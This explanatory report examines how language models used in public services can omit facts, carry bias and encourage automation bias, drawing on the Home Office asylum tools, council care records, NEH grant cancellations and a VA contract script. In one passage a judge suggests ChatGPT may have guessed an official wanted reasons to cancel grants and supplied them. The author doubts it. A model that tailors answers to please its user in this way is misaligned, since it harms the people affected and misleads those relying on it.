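Doubting the system did not reliably protect people from its bias. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them mostly resisted extreme bias that followed a familiar stereotype, with white men recommended for well-paid jobs and minority men for badly paid ones. Their choices changed by only 4% on average, but by 49% when the stereotype was reversed. They seem to have recognised only the kind of bias they had heard about. Several newer models favour minority applicants, so a reviewer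 who looks only for the familiar pattern could miss their bias.

Wilson and colleagues also found that participants made less stereotyped choices if they first took a test of their unconscious associations. The difference was about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The results probably apply best to public decisions that officials make quickly from short files, such as screening grant applications. They apply less well to an asylum claim, where an official may have interviewed the person, has to give written reasons and knows that a tribunal may check them. The participants were not recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. However, dropping the 15% of trials in which people chose the unqualified candidate removed the least careful reviewing, and people still followed the system in the remaining trials.

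Wilson and colleagues also cite several earlier hiring studies with mixed results on whether people strengthen or weaken a system's bias. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), 260 people chose between candidates with German and Turkish backgrounds, and they relied less on the recommendations when they noticed the bias. That seems to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' finding, but the tasks were different. A reviewer who distrusts a hiring recommendation can compare the CVs instead, while someone who has just learned about an unfamiliar policy from a slanted conversation has no other information to check it against.

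### When officials reject advice

Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice without enough checking, but frontline officials don't accept all the advice they get. *Street-Level AI* cites Kawakami and colleagues (2022) on child welfare workers who rejected an algorithm's recommendations when they didn't suit the family's circumstances, despite pressure from their institution to conform. It also cites Kuo and colleagues (2023), who found that both frontline workers and homeless people worried about bias in AI systems for homelessness services.

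The child welfare workers could reject the advice because they knew something that contradicted it, which suggests that officials may be better at catching context blindness than bias between groups. A housing officer who knows that local landlords turn away voucher holders will see at once what is wrong with a recommendation to offer vouchers. But the officer has no similar knowledge that would show that a score is slightly too low for one ethnic group. An official who has never worked in the area, or who has only ten minutes per case, may miss both problems.

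Letting officials override a model can also bring back their own bias. Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants from each of two equally deserving groups, and officials reverse a tenth of the refusals in one group but a twentieth in the other. The approval rates become 64% and 62%, so the officials' review has created a gap that wasn't in the model's decisions.

Officials' answers about whether they trust a tool, as in the Home Office's survey of its caseworkers, are weak evidence of what they would do with bad advice. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, even people who called the recommendations poor were 45% less likely to favour white men for well-paid jobs when the system recommended only minority candidates.

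### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer can catch a statement that conflicts with the file or with an interview. If a summary invents a heart condition, an official who has met the applicant may question it and check. But group bias usually isn't visible in any single case. In Rickman's test, Gemma used the word "complex" more often for men, but by the formula above, a reader would need about 1,900 summaries for each gender to detect that difference reliably. At 20 summaries a week, this would take more than three and a half years. Even then, the reader couldn't tell whether the model was biased or the men had more complex needs, because real files don't come in pairs that differ only by gender.

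Changes of tone are similarly hard to notice. Alessa, Somane and colleagues, in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested five families of models on summarising and checking news. The models changed the sentiment of the original material in 26% of cases. An official who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the original sounded more serious.

Omissions are the hardest fault to catch, because nothing in the summary looks wrong. None of the experiments above tested whether reviewers notice them, because participants could see the CVs, the household descriptions or their own first budget. An official reading a summary of a forty-page file has less to check it against. When Gemma wrote only of a woman's "health complications", the phrase was accurate, and a reader would have needed the original record to see what was missing. An official who wrote that record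 might remember, but one who received the case from a colleague would have to read the whole file and lose the time the summary was supposed to save.

Spot checks cost less, but they protect few individuals. Suppose 5% of summaries omit a fact that would change the decision, and an agency compares 50 of every 500 summaries with the full files. Careful checkers would have a 92% chance of finding at least one omission, but on average they would find only two or three of the 25 affected applicants. The other 22 or so would still have a faulty summary unless the agency also checked the remaining 450 files.

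## Evidence from systems in use: asylum, social care and benefits

The UK Home Office spot-checks asylum interview summaries written by a language model. Its specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 45, according to the department's replies to freedom of information requests, reported in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). Outsiders couldn't have produced that figure in a laboratory test, because they have neither the real transcripts nor the department's instructions to the model. Records from live systems can also show how much time staff save, whether they trust a tool, and which unapproved tools they use.

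Records from systems in use usually provide little basis for comparison. An agency seldom handles the same case with and without the tool, and it decides what to measure and release. Even when it publishes an error rate, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the errors affect one group more than another.

### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

A caseworker decides whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, based on the applicant's interview and information about the country they fled. The Home Office has a tool for each of these sources. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in different countries.

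All asylum caseworkers got the policy search tool in July 2025. The summarisation tool went live on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible. Open Rights Group identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, though Illingworth found no published government document that names it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), WIRED magazine named the older GPT-4, and OpenAI told the magazine that it would retire that model in January. The Home Office would need to repeat its checks after any change of model.

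### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tested a summarisation tool and a policy search tool between May and December 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had a tool with colleagues who did not, providing a human baseline that most laboratory tests lack. Staff logged 334 cases with the summarisation tool and 95 without it, and 270 cases with policy search and 214 without it. Summaries cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, and policy search saved 37 minutes per case.

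Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. When the Home Office later reviewed a sample of decisions, it found that those made with and without the tool were of similar quality. But that result covers only summaries that passed the specialists' check, so it can't show what happens when a caseworker relies on a faulty one.

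The survey results are also less reliable than they look because few people responded. The widely quoted finding that 23% of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries is based on six people out of 26. Of the same 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. For policy search, the 5% who lacked confidence in its accuracy were two of the 39 people who answered.

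The Home Office judged the quality of decisions with Calibre, its system for recording quality checks. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, raises doubts about Calibre. Inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office calculated 62% for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. When senior caseworkers reviewed technical specialists' performance, they rated only 38% of the specialists' work on decisions satisfactory. With such an uncertain measure, a small effect on decision quality could easily go unnoticed.

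### How an omission could change a decision

In an invented case, a woman says in her interview that she attended two protests. Thirty pages later, she mentions that police went to her mother's house and asked for her by name after she had left the country. The summary includes the protests but not the police visit.

Her caseworker then asks the policy search tool about the risk to people who have protested. It replies, correctly, that the authorities rarely pursue ordinary participants but do pursue people they have identified. The summary makes the woman look like an ordinary participant, so the caseworker refuses her claim. Neither tool has produced a false sentence, but the policy search tool's advice is unsuitable because the prompt lacks the decisive fact. Missing information of this kind is the simplest cause of context blindness.

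A caseworker who relies on the summary instead of reading the whole transcript might miss the police visit. The pilot version made checking harder because its designers, to keep the tool simple, left out references to the transcript. The woman would probably notice the gap at once, but applicants never see the summary and can correct only the record of the interview. In April 2026 Norris confirmed that the department gives applicants no details of the tools it uses.

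Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion*, written by lawyers the group commissioned and published in March 2026, explains the legal risk of relying on summaries. A caseworker must consider every material fact. If the caseworker relies on a summary instead of the transcript and the summary omits a material fact, the decision may be unlawful because it ignores relevant evidence. If the summary contains a false statement, the decision may rest on a material error of fact. The lawyers also argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the tools and show them the output.

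This is advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling, and it relies on public information. The lawyers assumed, apparently wrongly, that caseworkers could not trace policy search answers back to their sources. Pilot users reported getting sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries.

### Checks since the rollout

Open Rights Group argues that the summarisation tool makes more errors in live use than it did in the pilot.

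| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Grounds for failing a summary | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after a second |

The 15% comes from a second review of 56 summaries that had failed or that reviewers had flagged, in which 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's conclusion that both rates are significantly higher than the pilot's.

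If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate was probably between 17% and 28% at first review and between 11% and 20% after the second. Both ranges are above 9%. The figures show that faulty summaries are common, but not that the tool has become worse, because the two checks used different criteria. The specialists now score each summary for relevance, including whether it omits the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low relevance score can't fail it. A summary that omitted the police visit might therefore pass in 2026, although the pilot's specialists should have removed it. By the pilot's standard, the live rate could be higher than 22%. On the other hand, the usefulness test might fail a summary that is accurate but badly organised.

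Open Rights Group's best-known figure is that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, so the calculation uses an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months, which may well be too high. According to Tuckett, only about 58,500 cases were waiting for an initial decision in October 2025, and the tool was in use for only the last few days of April. If it wrote 20,000 summaries, the experts checked 1%.

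A random sample of 203 summaries estimates the overall error rate about equally well whether the tool produced 20,000 summaries or 70,000. The problem for applicants is that experts did not check at least about 99% of the summaries. When an MP asked how the department stopped inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris replied that the tool cannot decide a claim and is only an aid.

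Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but they sent only seven reports in four months. If the tool wrote 20,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, there would have been 3,000 to report. Either caseworkers rarely notice the faults or they rarely report them.

Even less is known about the accuracy of policy search. In the pilot, the Home Office asked users how confident they were in its answers but did not publish a measure of how often the answers were right. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that experts were still testing the tool, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. Tuckett's inspectors found that the tool's reliability "varied" but gave no error rate.

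The Home Office plans no independent audit because it says the tools are still at an early stage. The chief inspector's office has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its inspection topics for next year, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the WIRED report. The UK's data regulator is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell the group how staff use the tools.

### The Home Office's own case

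The department's main defence is that trained caseworkers make every decision. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. In another answer, Norris said the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had reviewed and agreed the methods of both pilots. The department has promised to publish updated evaluations.

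Caseworkers who follow the rule should find any fact that a summary omits, but they can read a long transcript without comparing it with the summary. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office does not require that comparison.

The time savings also appear to conflict with the rule. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49 per transcript. Illingworth argues that the tool can save this time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. A more innocent explanation is that caseworkers who have already read the transcript may use the summary as a reminder instead of rereading the whole transcript, and pilot users did describe the summary as a refresher. The Home Office could find out which explanation is right by timing first and later readings separately.

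Caseworkers are also under pressure to work quickly, which could encourage automation bias. In the inspectors' survey of July 2025, 84% of 252 caseworkers thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2% thought they prioritised quality.

So far, there is no sign that the tools have sped up the whole system. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. But these figures don't show that the tools slowed the work, because staffing and the mix of cases could also have changed.

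### No error rates by nationality, language or sex

The published figures do not include error rates by nationality, language or sex. The closest evidence comes from the summarisation pilot, where the Home Office compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference between cases handled with and without the tool. It acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test all characteristics fully.

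Even that comparison could have detected only a very large effect. If half of all applicants succeed, 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points in the success rate. If the most common nationality made up a quarter of the cases, the difference within that nationality would have to be about 33 points for the same chance of detection. For policy search, the Home Office reported similar outcomes across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, but it published no numbers.

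The checks since the rollout are too small to fill this gap. Suppose 20% of summaries fail for one language group and 30% for another. By the formula in the previous section, reliably detecting that difference would take about 290 summaries per group, but the Home Office checked only 203 in total.

The department says it has completed equality impact assessments for both tools and that these show it is meeting its legal duty. However, it refused to release the one for the summarisation tool to the campaign group Foxglove, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. It may also lack the data for a thorough assessment. In 2023, inspectors recommended that it routinely collect data on vulnerability and protected characteristics, such as sex and race. In November 2025, it reported extending the deadline for this to the end of March 2026.

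The public record therefore neither shows nor rules out bias in either tool. Rickman's care-record test doesn't resolve this because it didn't include GPT-4o. Even equal failure rates wouldn't rule out bias, because summaries of women's interviews might fail no more often than summaries of men's but omit more serious facts. Measuring amplification would also require knowing the gap between groups when the tools aren't used.

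### The process the tools joined

Asylum casework had serious problems before either tool was in general use. Under the Home Office's scoring system, a decision can be badly made but still reach the right outcome. The table shows the inspectors' analysis of routine checks.

| Year to | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, but outcome correct | Unsatisfactory and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
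| March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

(The last two periods overlap.)

These figures give a human baseline, but they can't be compared directly with the failure rate for summaries, because a good decision can follow a bad summary. Quality was also improving before all caseworkers had the policy search tool, so a further rise would not prove that the tools had helped.

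A summary also can't include facts that the interview missed. Caseworkers had a two-hour target for interviews, and inspectors found that some had asked applicants to limit their answers or not explored important facts. If an interviewer cuts off the woman in the example before she mentions the police, even a perfect summary will omit the visit.

Appeals could reveal such mistakes, but after a change of computer system the Home Office could not send data on appeal outcomes to its decision-making units. A judge might find a fact that a summary had left out without the unit learning of it. New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24. This steepest known increase came before the tools, so the rising number of appeals is not evidence against them.

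In the July 2025 survey, 15% of caseworkers had used an AI tool other than the two approved ones as part of an interview or decision. The inspectors found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, though managers said they had dealt with these cases.

In July 2026, a judge found that the Home Office had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child based on an official note that probably never existed (*Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*, Betty de G., 2026). The note supposedly said that they could safely return to Morocco. According to Bot Mutiny, the judge accused the department of citing a document that an AI system had invented, but there is no evidence that either of the two approved tools was involved.

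The department is working on further tools. In December 2025, Norris told Parliament that they included an assistant for writing asylum letters.

### Notes and summaries in social care

Winson reports in *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* that more than half of England's councils use language models for this purpose. The figure is a share of councils, not cases, so a council running a small trial could count the same as one where every social worker uses a tool daily.

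Winson describes Rickman's independent study, which found that Gemma played down women's needs and Llama 3 did not. Rickman ran the models outside the councils, so the study can't show how often a council's own tool omits a need or whether anyone has lost care as a result.

A council would struggle to answer that from its own decisions. Suppose 60% of men and 57% of women with the same needs get a care package. Detecting this gap reliably would take about 4,200 assessments of each sex, and in practice their needs would differ too. Several councils could pool their records, but only if they used the same model in much the same way. Repeating Rickman's test on the council's own tool would be quicker, but it would cover only the summaries, not the decisions.

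Note-taking tools are harder to audit than tools that summarise existing files. The Home Office's specialists can compare a summary with the interview transcript. If a model writes a social worker's notes from a conversation, a checker needs a recording or a full transcript. Without either, the notes may be the only record of the visit, and an omission would carry into every later summary of the file.

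### Benefits in US states

US states are starting to use similar tools in benefits administration. Al Bayan's *أكسيوس* (2026), an Arabic summary of a report by the news site Axios, gives three examples. Some states have chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify unemployment claims. Florida legislators included an AI system to check food aid eligibility in the 2027 budget. Nevada has turned to a language model for unemployment appeals, where a faulty summary could do particular harm because appeals are supposed to correct earlier mistakes.

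The Axios examples don't include error rates or results by group. They also carry different risks. A chatbot that misstates a rule may discourage someone from applying, and the agency will have no refusal on file to review. A mistaken eligibility check leaves a record but can stop a family's food aid.

States have a strong reason to automate these checks because stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility reviews for Medicaid and food aid, due next year, will add to their workload. Health policy analysts warn that automated checks could exclude people who qualify because of small discrepancies, such as slightly different income figures on two applications.

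More frequent reviews could also widen the gap in wrongful exclusions between groups, even if the software stays the same. Suppose each check wrongly excludes 1% of eligible people with steady wages and 3% of those whose income varies from week to week. With one check a year, the gap is 2 percentage points. With two checks a year, 2.0% of the first group and 5.9% of the second are wrongly excluded at least once if the errors are independent, so the gap nearly doubles to 3.9 points.

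The best-documented failure in the Axios report involved an older algorithm, not a language model. Arkansas used it to decide how many hours of home care people should get, and it arbitrarily cut the hours of thousands of residents. Residents sued successfully, and the case showed that officials had never forecast the size of the cuts and had no staff who could explain how the algorithm worked.

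## Evidence from court records: US grants and contracts cancelled with a model's help

A lawsuit can force a government to hand over emails, spreadsheets and the prompts its staff gave a model. Such records exist for the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds historical research, archives and museums. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholars and their associations sued.

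On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The 143-page opinion draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. She decided the case without a trial because the main facts were not in dispute.

### From a spreadsheet to a cancelled grant

An expert panel, NEH staff and an advisory council normally review each application before the chair decides. NEH had rarely cancelled a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, both for breaking the terms of the grant.

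In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its links to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology".

Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over in March. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and listed some of the results as "Craziest Grants". His search terms did not include "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual", according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026).

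Fox then used ChatGPT on the 1,162 grants that staff had marked "N/A":

1. He took the short description of each grant from the NEH spreadsheet. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or look at project websites.
2. He gave ChatGPT the description with a fixed question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain itself in under 120 characters, or roughly 20 words.
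3. He copied the answers into a spreadsheet, where the explanations became the "DEI Rationale".
4. He added all the grants that NEH staff had flagged, which brought the number labelled as DEI to 1,057.

Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, received the list without knowing that a model had written the reasons. In an email on 1 April, he asked DOGE to spare the projects his staff had marked "N/A", which he called "harmless", but acknowledged that the decision belonged to Fox and Cavanaugh. They refused. Fox sent the cancellation letters that week with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version cited the president's agenda and the agency's priorities but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so its recipients could not dispute the model's reasoning.

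### What ChatGPT answered

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Restoring the oldest surviving Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed US building and waste rules | It shows how the industry influenced city officials |
| A documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust | It covers gender-based violence and amplifies marginalised voices |

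The first two answers are wrong on any ordinary meaning of DEI, but Fox agreed with the third. He testified that any grant about a particular minority group, whether defined by race, ethnicity, culture, gender or religion, counted as DEI. By that standard, he also thought ChatGPT was right to flag a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, since it focused on Black people.

Single words seem to have triggered some of the answers. A whaling museum wanted to build an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT gave the inclusive experience as its reason for flagging the project. Other answers did not reflect facts that should have mattered to a US agency. ChatGPT flagged a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, although American governments of both parties had condemned that persecution.

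The wording of Fox's question is a simple explanation for ChatGPT's answers. He asked whether projects related to DEI "at all", and most projects in the humanities relate to culture or identity in some way. McMahon suggests a more complicated explanation, that ChatGPT may have worked out from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but ChatGPT would have needed access to the earlier requests, and it still answered "No" several hundred times.

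The required format may also have contributed. A model that answers directly, without reasoning first, has to write "Yes" before the explanation, so it can only use the explanation to justify an answer it has already given. McMahon also mentions ChatGPT's tendency to hallucinate, but the reasons quoted in the opinion mostly describe the projects accurately. For example, ChatGPT was right that the history of plastics was about industry influence on city officials, but wrong to call that DEI.

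### How much the answers mattered

DOGE's final lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel and 40 to keep. Of these, 1,057 had been labelled as DEI. Neither NEH staff nor ChatGPT had flagged the other 460 or so, but DOGE cancelled about 420 of them too. It treated grants from the Biden years as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. The grants it kept were largely for archives, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

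| | Grants | Cancelled | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as DEI by staff or ChatGPT | 1,057 | 1,057 | 100% |
| Not labelled as DEI | about 460 | about 420 | about 91% |

A "No" from ChatGPT therefore did very little to protect a grant from cancellation. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could go on the list to keep, so a "Yes" meant the grant could not be kept.

By the same figures, ChatGPT answered "No" to about 460 of the 1,162 grants and "Yes" to about 700, if the lists cover the same grants. It would then have supplied about two thirds of the 1,057 DEI labels, all for grants in which NEH's own staff had seen no link to DEI.

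These labels are not evidence of bias amplification. Testing for that would require flagging rates by group for both staff and ChatGPT. The American Council of Learned Societies points out that ChatGPT never cited a focus on white people, men or another majority group as its reason for flagging a project. But that pattern is expected when the question is about DEI, so it reflects the question more than any bias in the model.

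### The ruling

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds.

**Free speech.** The US government can choose its own message, but NEH grants pay for other people's speech. It may not withdraw them because it dislikes a viewpoint. The government argued that it need not subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon accepted this but noted that Congress had set no limit on DEI to enforce. In fact, the law directs NEH to support work on the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community".

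**Equal protection.** DOGE sorted grants by characteristics such as race, sex, religion and national origin, and this sorting had no rational link to a legitimate government interest, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that DOGE "blatantly used" such characteristics.

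Congress gave power over the grants to NEH's chair and none to DOGE. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, but his email and the rejection of his advice contradicted this.

The government also argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and wrote that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason.

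None of these grounds depends on the use of a language model. If Fox and Cavanaugh had sorted the grants by hand for the same purpose, they would still have lacked authority and penalised a viewpoint. The ruling rejects the idea that a model's involvement reduces the government's responsibility, but it doesn't forbid agencies to use language models.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The appeal may depend on which court should hear the case. The government says that grants are contracts, so the dispute belongs in a specialist court for money claims, and the Supreme Court has accepted a similar argument in emergency orders about other grants. McMahon found that those orders didn't apply because the scholars relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power, not on a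 contractual right to be paid. If the appeal court disagrees, it could overturn her ruling without questioning the evidence of how DOGE used ChatGPT.

### Would a careful prompt have helped?

A careful prompt would have defined DEI, supplied the full application, asked the model to quote the passage that supported its answer, and allowed it to answer "unclear". Before relying on the prompt, Fox could have tested it on a sample of grants that NEH staff had already rated and looked into the disagreements. These steps would probably have taken the Dutch house and the history of plastics off the DEI list.

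These grants might still have been cancelled with a better prompt. If it had turned all of ChatGPT's roughly 700 "Yes" answers into "No", and DOGE had then spared 9% of those grants, as it did with the other unlabelled grants, only about 60 more would have been saved.

Given a better prompt that used Fox's own definition, the model would still have flagged the Holocaust documentary, along with every other project about a minority group. Fox wanted that result, so the output would have served an unlawful aim more accurately. If the prompt had contained NEH's founding law, the output might have included the fact that Congress wanted the agency to fund such work. But Fox was using the model to find grants to cancel, and he never asked it whether cancelling them was lawful.

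There was also human review, but McDonald had no power to stop the cancellations. He objected to such cancellations at the time, and when lawyers later showed him some of the reasons, he said they made no sense. A caseworker using the Home Office's asylum tools, by contrast, has the authority to reject a faulty summary. Fox and Cavanaugh's acceptance of the model's answers looks like automation bias, but it is hard to distinguish from wanting the grants gone.

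### An AI script for Veterans Affairs contracts

A better prompt could have helped more at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. Officials there said they wanted to keep the contracts that patients depended on. In June 2025, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on a DOGE script that used a language model to choose contracts to cancel. The report was based on the script's code and a leaked list of its results.

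Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, wrote the first version of the script by his second day in the job. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the department had about 76,000. The script prompted the model to extract details such as each contract's value, then to classify whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel it. The main test was whether the work directly supported patient care. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

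It saw only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said that he had to use an older OpenAI model that the department had already paid for. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica and the experts it consulted found several kinds of error:

- **Wrong values.** The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A public database already had the correct figures.
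- **Essential services.** It flagged internet connections because they were several steps removed from patient care.
- **Missing information.** For one contract, it failed to find any of the details it was looking for, assumed that the work was administrative and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, and its text called them critical safety devices.

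Supplying the full text would probably have corrected the last error, and an instruction to leave a contract alone when information was missing would have made it less likely. Avoiding other errors required facts from outside the contract. The script flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that the department's own staff could do the work, but Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze kept the department from hiring people to do it. No contract would have mentioned the freeze, so even with the full text, a model would have missed it unless someone added it to the prompt.

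The prompt also contained clarifications based on earlier runs. ProPublica found that every clarification made in response to a past error addressed a case where the model had flagged too few contracts. Correcting only this kind of error makes a system flag more contracts, even if each correction is reasonable.

This prompt also left DEI undefined, yet the model flagged very few contracts as DEI. Procurement experts explained that the opening pages of a contract rarely contain information about it. An undefined term therefore doesn't always produce hundreds of false alarms. The NEH prompt, by contrast, asked only about DEI, and descriptions of humanities projects contain many words that can be linked to it.

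### The department's reply

The department called its review a "commonsense precedent" and said that its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, checked contracts several times before cancelling any. Lavingia said that staff had corrected the wrong values, and that nobody should run his code and simply follow its output. But some staff told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Staff also said that before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the defence to 255 characters.

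It is unclear how much the script influenced the cancellations. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, and reporters found at least two dozen of them on the script's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. But if the department had picked 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been among the 2,000 that the model flagged. Two dozen is not much more than that, though the true number could be higher because the department had not released a full list for the reporters to check.

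Senator Richard Blumenthal said the approach meant "wholesale slashing" based on keywords, according to Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025). The public evidence neither confirms this nor supports the department's assurance that its checks worked. ProPublica reported that Blumenthal and another senator later asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

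### What single cases can prove

The NEH case shows, step by step, how officials used a language model's careless answers to help take money away from real people. No laboratory test could have shown that. The Veterans Affairs case shows that a model made serious errors on real contracts, and the surviving prompts help explain them, but the evidence doesn't link those errors to particular cancellations.

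These two cases don't show how often such failures happen across the thousands of AI uses that US agencies report. The public learns of such cases because someone sues or leaks documents, which people seldom do when a system works well. Some failures also stay hidden. The government first gave the court 27 documents on the NEH cancellations, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. ChatGPT's role emerged only after McMahon ordered a wider search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. An inventory compiled by NEH would probably have missed it as well, since the agency's acting chair did not know about it.

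The examples in a judgment or a news report are not a fair sample either. Lawyers, judges and reporters choose the ones that make their point best, so we can't use the Dutch house and the whaling museum to estimate what share of ChatGPT's 700 or so "Yes" answers were wrong. Researchers could estimate it by drawing 200 of those answers at random from the spreadsheet and asking humanities scholars to judge the same descriptions against a written definition of DEI, without seeing ChatGPT's answers. If the scholars rejected 60 of the 200, the error rate for all 700 would probably be between 25% and 35%. That estimate would apply only to this prompt and this version of ChatGPT.

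## Remedies that have been tested and legal duties to test

A better prompt would have saved few of the humanities grants, because the officials who used the model wanted to cancel them. Technical remedies can do more where officials want fair decisions. Researchers have tested several, but most tests of remedies for bias concern hiring, not public services.

### Removing identity details

The simplest remedy is to delete names and other identifying details from a file before giving it to the model, but the remaining facts can still reveal a person's group. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Small Changes, Big Impact* using 100 CVs without names, each matched to a real job advert in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each CV, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups.

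Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.97. Without the languages, the score fell to 0.13. The model could infer almost nothing about gender from the languages, but its F1 score for gender rose from 0.47 to 0.98 when the activities, volunteering and hobbies were included.

These details also affected the results. When 18 models scored the CVs, versions associated with Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally did better than those associated with Malay and Indian candidates. The best and worst of the eight groups differed by about 6 percentage points in how often they reached the top score for a job. Chance would produce some gap among eight groups, but the models ranked them in largely the same order. Some hobbies might also suggest useful skills, which could explain some of the gap.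 But in a further test of four models, only the stated language differed, and the Chinese-associated version still won most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

Deleting names after a model has used them can also fail to hide a person's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave models anonymous German job profiles, added a man's or woman's name to each, and asked for a CV. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple program could still tell from the remaining words which CVs had been written for women, with an accuracy of 82.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for guessing. The clearest clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist that the models used more for women. The CVs showed almost no trace of whether the name had been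 German or Turkish.

Leininger and colleagues stress that being able to recover a person's gender doesn't prove discrimination. But their result suggests that an office should remove identity details before a model writes anything. If Gemma has already left a condition out of a woman's care summary, deleting her name from the summary won't restore it.

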